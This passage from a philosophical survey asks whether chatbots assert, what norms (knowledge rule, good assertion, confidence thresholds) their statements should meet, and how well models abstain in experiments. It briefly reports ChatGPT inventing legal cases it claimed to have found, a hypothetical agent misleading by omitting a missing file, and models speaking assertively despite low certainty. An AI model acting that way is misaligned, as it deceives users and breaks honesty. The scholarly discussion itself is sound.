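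Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machines cannot assert because they cannot be responsible for what they do. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they hold that anyone who asserts something takes on responsibility for justifying it to others. In their view, we can hold something responsible only if it could conceivably feel remorse, and we learn to tell real remorse from pretence by looking at faces and bodies. We would not know what signs of remorse to look for in something like a filing cabinet. However, their argument works equally well with any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents.

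Sparrow and Flenady also conclude that a machine's statements give nobody a reason to believe anything unless some person accepts responsibility for them. This goes too far, because a tree's rings can give us a reason to believe that it is eighty years old, though nobody accepts responsibility for them. A chatbot's record of accuracy could likewise give us a reason to believe its next answer. The more defensible claim is that a user cannot take a machine's word for anything.

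Kelp and Simion could treat responsibility as one of the devices that keep assertion reliable rather than as part of what assertion is. But they argue that the compulsive liar makes assertions partly because his hearers hold him responsible for the truth of what he says. If that is evidence that he asserts, then the fact that nobody can properly hold chatbots responsible counts against the view that they make assertions. Kneer's participants blamed the robot, but people can blame something that isn't responsible.

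### The argument from respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts closer to Kelp, treating assertion as a way of transmitting knowledge and citing Kelp's 2018 article in support of the idea that there is such a kind of speech. The argument turns on what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from a conversation and to act accordingly. It has six steps:

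1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So these models cannot speak cooperatively.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the most successful assertions do.
5. Only something that can speak cooperatively is able to pass on knowledge in that way.
6. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

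Step 2 may seem odd, because developers train chatbots to serve users' goals. Almotahari defends it indirectly, arguing that people who cooperate owe one another respect in return for respect, since otherwise one of them benefits unfairly from the other's efforts. You owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walk away while they are mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no respect for you that you could return.

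The judgement about the browser tab is surely right, but it may show only that the chatbot cannot be wronged, not that it takes no account of what its user wants. Almotahari allows that adults can have discursive respect for very young children without demanding it back, because they are so unequal. A machine that serves people's goals but cannot suffer from their rudeness might be another exception. Almotahari accepts that very young children "assert" only in a loose, everyday sense, and would probably reply that neither case is fully cooperative conversation. That is consistent, but it makes the technical sense of "assertion" much narrower than the ordinary one.

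Kelp and Simion have more reason to reject step 4. Things can share a function and perform it differently, as a fish's heart and a human heart do. Even if human speakers usually pass on knowledge by cooperating, it doesn't follow that every assertion must be able to work this way. Almotahari can fairly answer that the method matters, because clock readings and monkeys' alarm calls can also give reliable information, and they are not assertions. Kelp and Simion therefore need something besides function to distinguish assertion from other signals.

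Almotahari also questions whether language models understand English. A speaker who understands what it is for an English sentence to be true knows how to let truth guide her assertions, just as a chess player who understands what winning is knows how to let it guide her moves. If language models lack the respect for truth that this guidance involves, they may not grasp truth in English. Even then, the sentences they produce would still have meaning on Stone and Stojnić's view.

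### Positions in between

Several philosophers try to explain why chatbots seem to assert without crediting them with everything that human speakers have. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that machines make proxy assertions, in which one party asserts something through another. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and he is responsible for what she says. Nickel holds that people or companies are likewise responsible for what a machine says, if anybody is.

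The main difficulty is identifying who speaks through a general-purpose chatbot. A police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines endorses the fines in advance, but OpenAI has not endorsed every sentence ChatGPT might produce. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* makes the related argument that proxy accounts leave nobody responsible for much of what chatbots say, so either chatbots do not speak or we must broaden our notion of responsibility.

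Butlin and Viebahn also point out that someone who reads out another person's script is merely a conduit, whereas a spokesperson with some freedom makes her own assertions about what her employer believes. If a chatbot is like the reader, the proxy account ignores how much it contributes, but if it is like the spokesperson, the objections about understanding, belief and sanction still apply. The comparison with the reader seems more defensible, because a machine can do much of the work of composing a message without asserting it. Proxy assertion is then convincing where a company clearly stands behind its chatbot's answers, as an airline might when its chatbot states the baggage allowance. The proxy account also fits Kelp and Simion's argument for the knowledge rule, since companies do mind criticism.

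Mallory thinks chatbot users engage in make-believe. On this view, a chatbot's sentences literally mean nothing, but users can learn about the world by treating the chatbot as a character who speaks. Similarly, we can learn where the town of Crotone is by imagining Italy as a boot and hearing that Crotone lies on the arch. Mallory uses this idea to defend the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. The secretary had watched him write the program, yet asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Mallory thinks she was only imagining a listener, whereas Weizenbaum thought such people were deluded.

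This is a more charitable and plausible account of the secretary. But Williams and Bayne object that it leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a pocket calculator, only that the chatbot is a better prop. The account also depends on the claim that chatbot sentences are meaningless, which Stone and Stojnić give good reason to reject. If Mallory is right, Kelp and Simion's norms do not apply directly to chatbots, because pretending that something asserts does not make it assert.

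Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why a computer's announcement over an airport loudspeaker isn't an assertion if the same announcement from an employee is. The two have the same function, sound the same, and give travellers knowledge in the same way. Freiman and Miller introduced the notion of quasi-testimony for machine speech but, as Freiman acknowledges in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024), did not develop it. Freiman replaces it with AI-testimony, which has three conditions. The output must have propositional content, a machine must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and it must strike people as similar to human speech. This avoids attributing a mind to the machine, but it provides no standard for telling good machine testimony from bad, since a fluent chatbot that made everything up would satisfy all three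 conditions.

Williams and Bayne prefer to say that chatbots make proto-assertions, which have some features of full assertion but lack others or have them only in part. Their example is a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may not fully understand the words or the norms. Chatbots have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses, and Williams and Bayne do not claim that chatbots come closer to full assertion than toddlers do. In a talk on machine communication, Marsili similarly proposed that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees.

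The view that chatbots are proto-asserters is the most attractive of the middle positions, because it accommodates the mixed evidence about belief, understanding and sensitivity to criticism. Its main difficulty is deciding what else counts as a proto-asserter. Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer might, since it meets two of their three conditions on sanction. Williams and Bayne recognise the worry, and one could answer that the thermometer has almost none of the other relevant features. It is less clear what follows from being a proto-asserter. We correct a toddler who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, but we don't accuse her of breaking the knowledge rule. Kelp and Simion's standard of good assertion extends to such cases more easily than their rule does, since we can ask whether a partial assertion is disposed to give hearers knowledge.

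### Arora's criticism of functionalism

Arora, who also defends proxy assertion, rejects the argument that a machine's utterance is an assertion because it sounds like a person's and delivers the same content to its audience. Freiman and Miller's loudspeaker argument is of this kind, and Arora calls the view behind it "functionalist".

The functionalist view that Arora criticises concerns what an utterance does for its audience now, whereas Kelp and Simion's concerns what past assertions did and why people kept making them. Kelp and Simion also use function to explain what makes assertions good, not to decide which utterances are assertions. Arora's criticism therefore doesn't apply to them, but it would apply to anyone who argued from their theory that chatbots must make assertions because they inform people. An utterance can inform people without being an assertion, just as a heart-lung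 machine pumps blood without being a heart.

Kelp and Simion's account offers a better argument, based on ancestry. A heart that cannot pump is still a heart because it descends from hearts that did. A chatbot's statements might have a comparable ancestry, since Graham counts imitation and manufacture among the ways past benefits keep things in existence. Developers train the chatbot on human writing, so its sentence about paracetamol is a distant copy of statements by doctors and pharmacists that have benefited readers. Kelp and Simion do not make this argument, and copying alone cannot be enough, since a parrot that has learned to say "dinner's ready" also copies an assertion. Chatbots also learn from novels and lies as well as from textbooks. But developers reward chatbots for giving correct answers, whereas nobody trains the parrot to say its sentence only when dinner is ready.

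## What standard would a chatbot's statements have to meet?

If a chatbot's statements fall under Kelp and Simion's norms, whether as full assertions or as something close to them, two standards apply. Under the knowledge rule, the chatbot may state that the daily limit for paracetamol is four grams only if it knows this. Under the standard of good assertion, the statement must be disposed to give the user that knowledge. People's assertions usually meet both standards or neither, because hearers mostly learn from speakers who know. But a chatbot could break the knowledge rule with every statement and still make good assertions.

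### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

Jennifer Lackey devised the best-known human case in which the norms lead to different verdicts. Stella is a devout creationist who teaches biology to schoolchildren. She thinks she has a duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it. The pupils believe her, and Lackey holds that they come to know it. If knowledge requires belief, Stella doesn't know it.

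Kelp and Simion argue, partly from cases like Stella's, that their account of good assertion does better than its standard rival, which starts from the knowledge rule. If a good assertion is simply one that obeys that rule, Stella's is bad. On their account it is good, because it is disposed to give her pupils knowledge, though it still breaks the rule. This explains why people find so little to object to in her lesson.

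Others deny that Stella is an exception to the rule. In four experiments in Turri's *Selfless assertions*, participants thought that speakers like her did believe and know what they said. Milić (2017) suggests that such speakers may be presenting a claim, which is a different speech act from asserting it.

Like Stella, a chatbot without beliefs does not know that what it states is true, but Stella has compared her own opinion with the textbook's and decided that her pupils should hear the textbook's. For a chatbot, the developer's choice of training text and rewards has to take the place of that decision. It matters how well this substitute works, because Stella's pupils learn from her only if she keeps to the science. If she made up one fossil in ten, they could hardly come to know about the other nine by taking her word for them.

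### Learning from a source that does not know

Many epistemologists accept that if a hearer knows something solely because a speaker told her, then the speaker knows it too. The principle rules out learning from Stella in this way. The idea is that testimony only passes knowledge along, so a hearer can't gain it from a speaker who lacks it. The principle belongs to a family of "counter-closure" principles, which trace knowledge back to its source.

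In *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, Baggio argues that these principles fail, starting with inference. A man reads 2:58 on his watch and infers that he is not late for a meeting at seven. It is actually 2:57, so his premise is false, yet he surely knows his conclusion. If he had discovered the error, he could have relied on the nearby truth that it was about 2:58.

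To discuss testimony, Baggio adds a second case to Stella's, about an imaginary medical system called HealthBot-X. A patient, Tom, has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years, and no doctor can explain them. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and history into the system, which suggests a rare neurological disorder and a blood test for it. The doctors accept the diagnosis and Tom improves with treatment. HealthBot-X has no beliefs, but Baggio holds that it gave the doctors knowledge.

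One objection is that the system only passes on the test result, which is the real source. Baggio replies with the example of a laboratory technician who distrusts conventional medicine but interprets the data reliably and writes an accurate report. We would still say that the doctors learned something from the technician. This is persuasive about the technician, but Tom's case is less suitable because the principle concerns hearers who rely solely on what they are told. Tom's doctors reviewed the system's reasons and had a test to confirm them. A better example is someone who asks a chatbot about the limit for paracetamol and simply believes the answer. If the chatbot is highly reliable about common medicines, it seems stubborn to insist that she cannot know the limit until we have settled whether the machine has beliefs.

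Baggio also distinguishes a weaker principle, on which only the first speaker in a chain of testimony has to know. The paracetamol answer satisfies it, since pharmacologists knew the limit and wrote it down. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is harder to fit into such a chain, because it produced structures that nobody had known. But a defender of the principle could class AlphaFold with scientific instruments, since it computes structures and doesn't tell anyone about them.

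If people can gain knowledge from a source that has none, Kelp and Simion's case for the knowledge rule is weaker for machines. Their argument depends on such cases being "rare exceptions", a phrase Ichikawa quotes. If chatbots know nothing but reliably inform people, these cases are common. Such a chatbot could follow the rule only by never stating anything, which would prevent its good assertions as well as its bad ones, so the standard worth applying to it is that of good assertion.

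### Whether a chatbot can know

The two norms would coincide again if chatbots could know things. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields truths. Internalists require the believer to have access to good reasons. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, side with the reliabilists and hold that an AI system can give justified outputs without understanding truth if it tracks the truth reliably. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that language models come close to reliabilist justification but argues that they lack reflective justification. Hila holds that they transmit information whose grounds people have already worked out.

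Neither answer settles whether the chatbot has beliefs that a reliable process could justify. Researchers often avoid this question by using the word "know" loosely. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared the standard philosophical definitions of knowledge with how researchers write about what language models "know", and found inconsistencies and gaps.

Reliability also depends on more than the model. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, considers the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". Logs and later checks can expose an error if a calibrated instrument produced the sentence, but nothing in the process can expose one if a model working from text alone produced it because such figures are common in laboratory reports. So a chatbot that looks up the paracetamol limit on a regulator's website may be in a position to know it, even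 if the same chatbot without web access is not.

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, grants that chatbots have knowledge in a pragmatic sense, much as we say a book contains knowledge, but denies that this knowledge guides what they do. The main example is chess, where a chatbot can recite every rule, including the obscure ones, play decently for a while and then make an illegal move. Broersen explains hallucinations in the same way, arguing that the content of what a chatbot has said does not constrain what it says next. On this view, more training would only hide the problem. A model trained on texts that misstated the rules of chess but recorded legal games would play legally and recite the wrong rules, with no means of detecting the conflict.

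The thought experiment shows that training on text can separate what a model says from what it does, but not that training on ordinary text leaves them separate. Similarly, a child brought up on lies about chess would not show that other children cannot follow its rules. There is also evidence that what models say and do are connected. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told models to answer a multiple-choice question only if their confidence was above a given level, and otherwise to ask for help. According to Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the experiments found that confidence predicts when models decline to answer and, in one model, has a causal effect on whether it declines. This control was imperfect, as GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when it needed only 10% confidence to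 answer.

Broersen's pragmatic sense of knowledge is too broad for the knowledge rule. Broersen treats a chatbot's answers as the knowledge it has, and adds that telling the truth is the one behaviour that cannot be separated from such knowledge. Whatever a chatbot stated would then count as known, so it could never break the rule. The rule makes sense only if knowledge is defined so that a chatbot can state something without knowing it.

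Knowing something might not always be enough to make stating it proper. Kelp (2020) sets out a puzzle about moral claims that someone accepts purely on another person's word. Passing on such a claim seems improper, although passing on what one knows is normally fine. If a chatbot has only other people's word for its moral views, a flat statement that eating meat is wrong might be improper in a way that its statement about paracetamol is not.

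### Confidence thresholds

Developers can work with confidence more easily than with knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer a test question only if it is more than t confident, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

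p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model that wants points should answer in just those cases. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points. Suppose that two models face 1,000 questions at that threshold:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 840 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 10 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 150 |
| Plain accuracy | 90% | 84% |
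| Score at t = 0.9 | 900 − 900 = 0 | 840 − 90 = 750 |

Model A has higher plain accuracy, which most tests reward, but under the new rule it scores no better than a model that answered nothing. Kelp and Simion's concern for reliability also favours Model B. If every right answer gives a user knowledge, 90% of Model A's statements do, compared with almost 99% of Model B's. Model A still informs people on 60 more questions, and someone who can easily check answers might prefer it.

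Other researchers use variants of this rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) fixes the penalty at four points, which makes answering worthwhile at 80% confidence. It applies the rule to products that look up documents before they answer. The test does not disclose the penalty to the products, so it measures how they behave as sold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) divides all the scores by the same amount, and cautions that such a rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

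A statement can meet a confidence threshold without being something the speaker knows. Suppose that Model B was 95% confident of each of its ten wrong answers, and that this was a fair estimate of its chances of being right. All ten answers then met the threshold but broke the knowledge rule, because nobody can know a falsehood. Raising t would make such errors rarer, but meeting the threshold would still not guarantee knowledge. If a lottery is large enough, a model could meet any threshold short of certainty by telling people that their tickets will lose, yet defenders of the knowledge rule think nobody is in a position to make that kind of statement. The threshold is much closer to the norm that Graham defends for people, which requires a speaker to meet some epistemic standard but does not require knowledge or truth.

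A chatbot can hedge instead of making a flat statement or staying silent, for example by saying that the limit is probably four grams. The hedge is useful only if it matches the model's level of certainty. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) found that the models of the time often gave assertive explanations even when measures of their internal certainty were low.

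### How well models keep to a threshold

Recent models are not good at following the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models in 2026. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than if they had declined every question. So fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at the 0.75 threshold were right, and fewer than 90% at the 0.9 threshold.

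Moon's own experiments, published in November 2026, used much smaller open models. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 versions tested scored worse than they would have by declining every question. Versions of OLMo 3 declined between 48% and 70% of the questions, and versions of Tulu 3 only 5% or 6%. When Moon told the models to answer every question, they got between 35% and 61% right, so there were many questions they should have declined.

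Moon then added one line to the prompt, telling the models to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain". The average rate of abstention rose from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the option to abstain, and hardly at all to the standard they had to meet.

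Perhaps the models could not tell how likely they were to be right. To check this, Moon gave them the threshold and the probability that an answer was correct, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a measure where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.037. Larger models may well do better, and a question about paracetamol is easier than the trivia in these tests. Still, the fact that a chatbot often says "I don't know" does not show that it holds its other statements to any standard.

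### What a chatbot leaves unsaid

The knowledge rule and the threshold restrict what a speaker may say but don't require her to say anything. A chatbot can therefore obey both and still mislead by omission. For example, a company might ask an AI agent to summarise a folder of contracts from which one file is missing. The agent could describe the other files correctly without mentioning the missing one, and readers would assume the summary was complete.

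The standard of good assertion also fails to identify the problem if we apply it to one sentence at a time. Suppose the chatbot correctly says that a healthy adult may take four grams of paracetamol a day, but does not mention that many cold remedies also contain it. Its statement gives the user knowledge, but she may still overdose.

One of the rival rules that Ichikawa lists, "Try to Inform", would help. It requires a speaker to assert something if she knows it and her audience does not. This is far too demanding as it stands, since nobody wants a chatbot to tell them everything it knows and they don't. A more sensible version would cover only what the user needs for the purpose at hand. Kelp and Simion have good reason to accept some rule of this kind, because a practice that exists to give people knowledge fails both when speakers withhold knowledge and when they assert things they don't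 know. For a chatbot, the duty could come from its deployment function. If a company deploys an agent to carry out tasks and report on them, an agent that doesn't mention a missing file does the reporting badly.

### Whether the user should believe it

In *Sharing Knowledge*, Kelp and Simion argue that hearers have duties too, including a duty to believe what speakers tell them. They start from Miranda Fricker's work on testimonial injustice, in which a hearer wrongs a speaker by giving her word too little weight, typically out of prejudice. They then explain the duty by the function of assertion, which assertions cannot fulfil if nobody believes them. The argument from injustice does not apply to chatbots, because a user who ignores one does it no injustice. The argument from function might apply, but it supports believing a chatbot only if doing so tends to produce knowledge.

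Simion has also argued that hearers are entitled to believe what they are told unless they have reason to doubt it. This entitlement needs explaining because people are free to lie. She argues that where a norm governs what people say, complying with it is the default for speakers, so believing them is the default for hearers. Whether the same holds for chatbots depends on whether a norm is in force for them as it is for people, who face sanctions for breaking it. Moon's results are discouraging, since telling a model which standard to meet did little to make it comply.

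Without a default in favour of belief, the user needs some way of checking. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, considers five methods that people use to judge claims they find online, and argues that each works badly for chatbots:

- **Authority.** A chatbot has a model of how people talk but no independent contact with what they talk about, so it cannot be an authority.
- **Style.** Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, but a chatbot can write like one whether or not what it says is true.
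- **Plausibility.** An absurd answer is a reason for doubt, but a plausible one may be no more than a guess that the chatbot does not mark as a guess.
- **Calibration.** People often test a source on what they already know and then trust it on the rest. ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well and then get a closely related but obscure thesis badly wrong.
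- **Sampling.** Asking several chatbots adds little, and a user who is going to consult ordinary sources anyway hardly needs the chatbot.

The objection to authority is the weakest of these. Magnus's examples come from 2023, when ChatGPT told a lawyer that it had found cases, which it had in fact invented, in legal databases it could not consult. A chatbot that searches the web and links to what it finds draws on something besides its training, and its user can follow the link. The point about calibration has held up better. A person's expertise rarely ends exactly where the listener's does, but a chatbot's reliability can change between similar questions, or when the same question is reworded.

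Magnus also doubts that statistics can help, because a chatbot's reliability varies with the topic and the phrasing, and companies keep changing their products. That is a good reason to distrust a single reliability figure for a whole chatbot, but a weaker objection to testing one version on one kind of question, such as the doses of common medicines, phrased in the many ways people ask it. Few users could run such a test, but the company could run it and publish the results.
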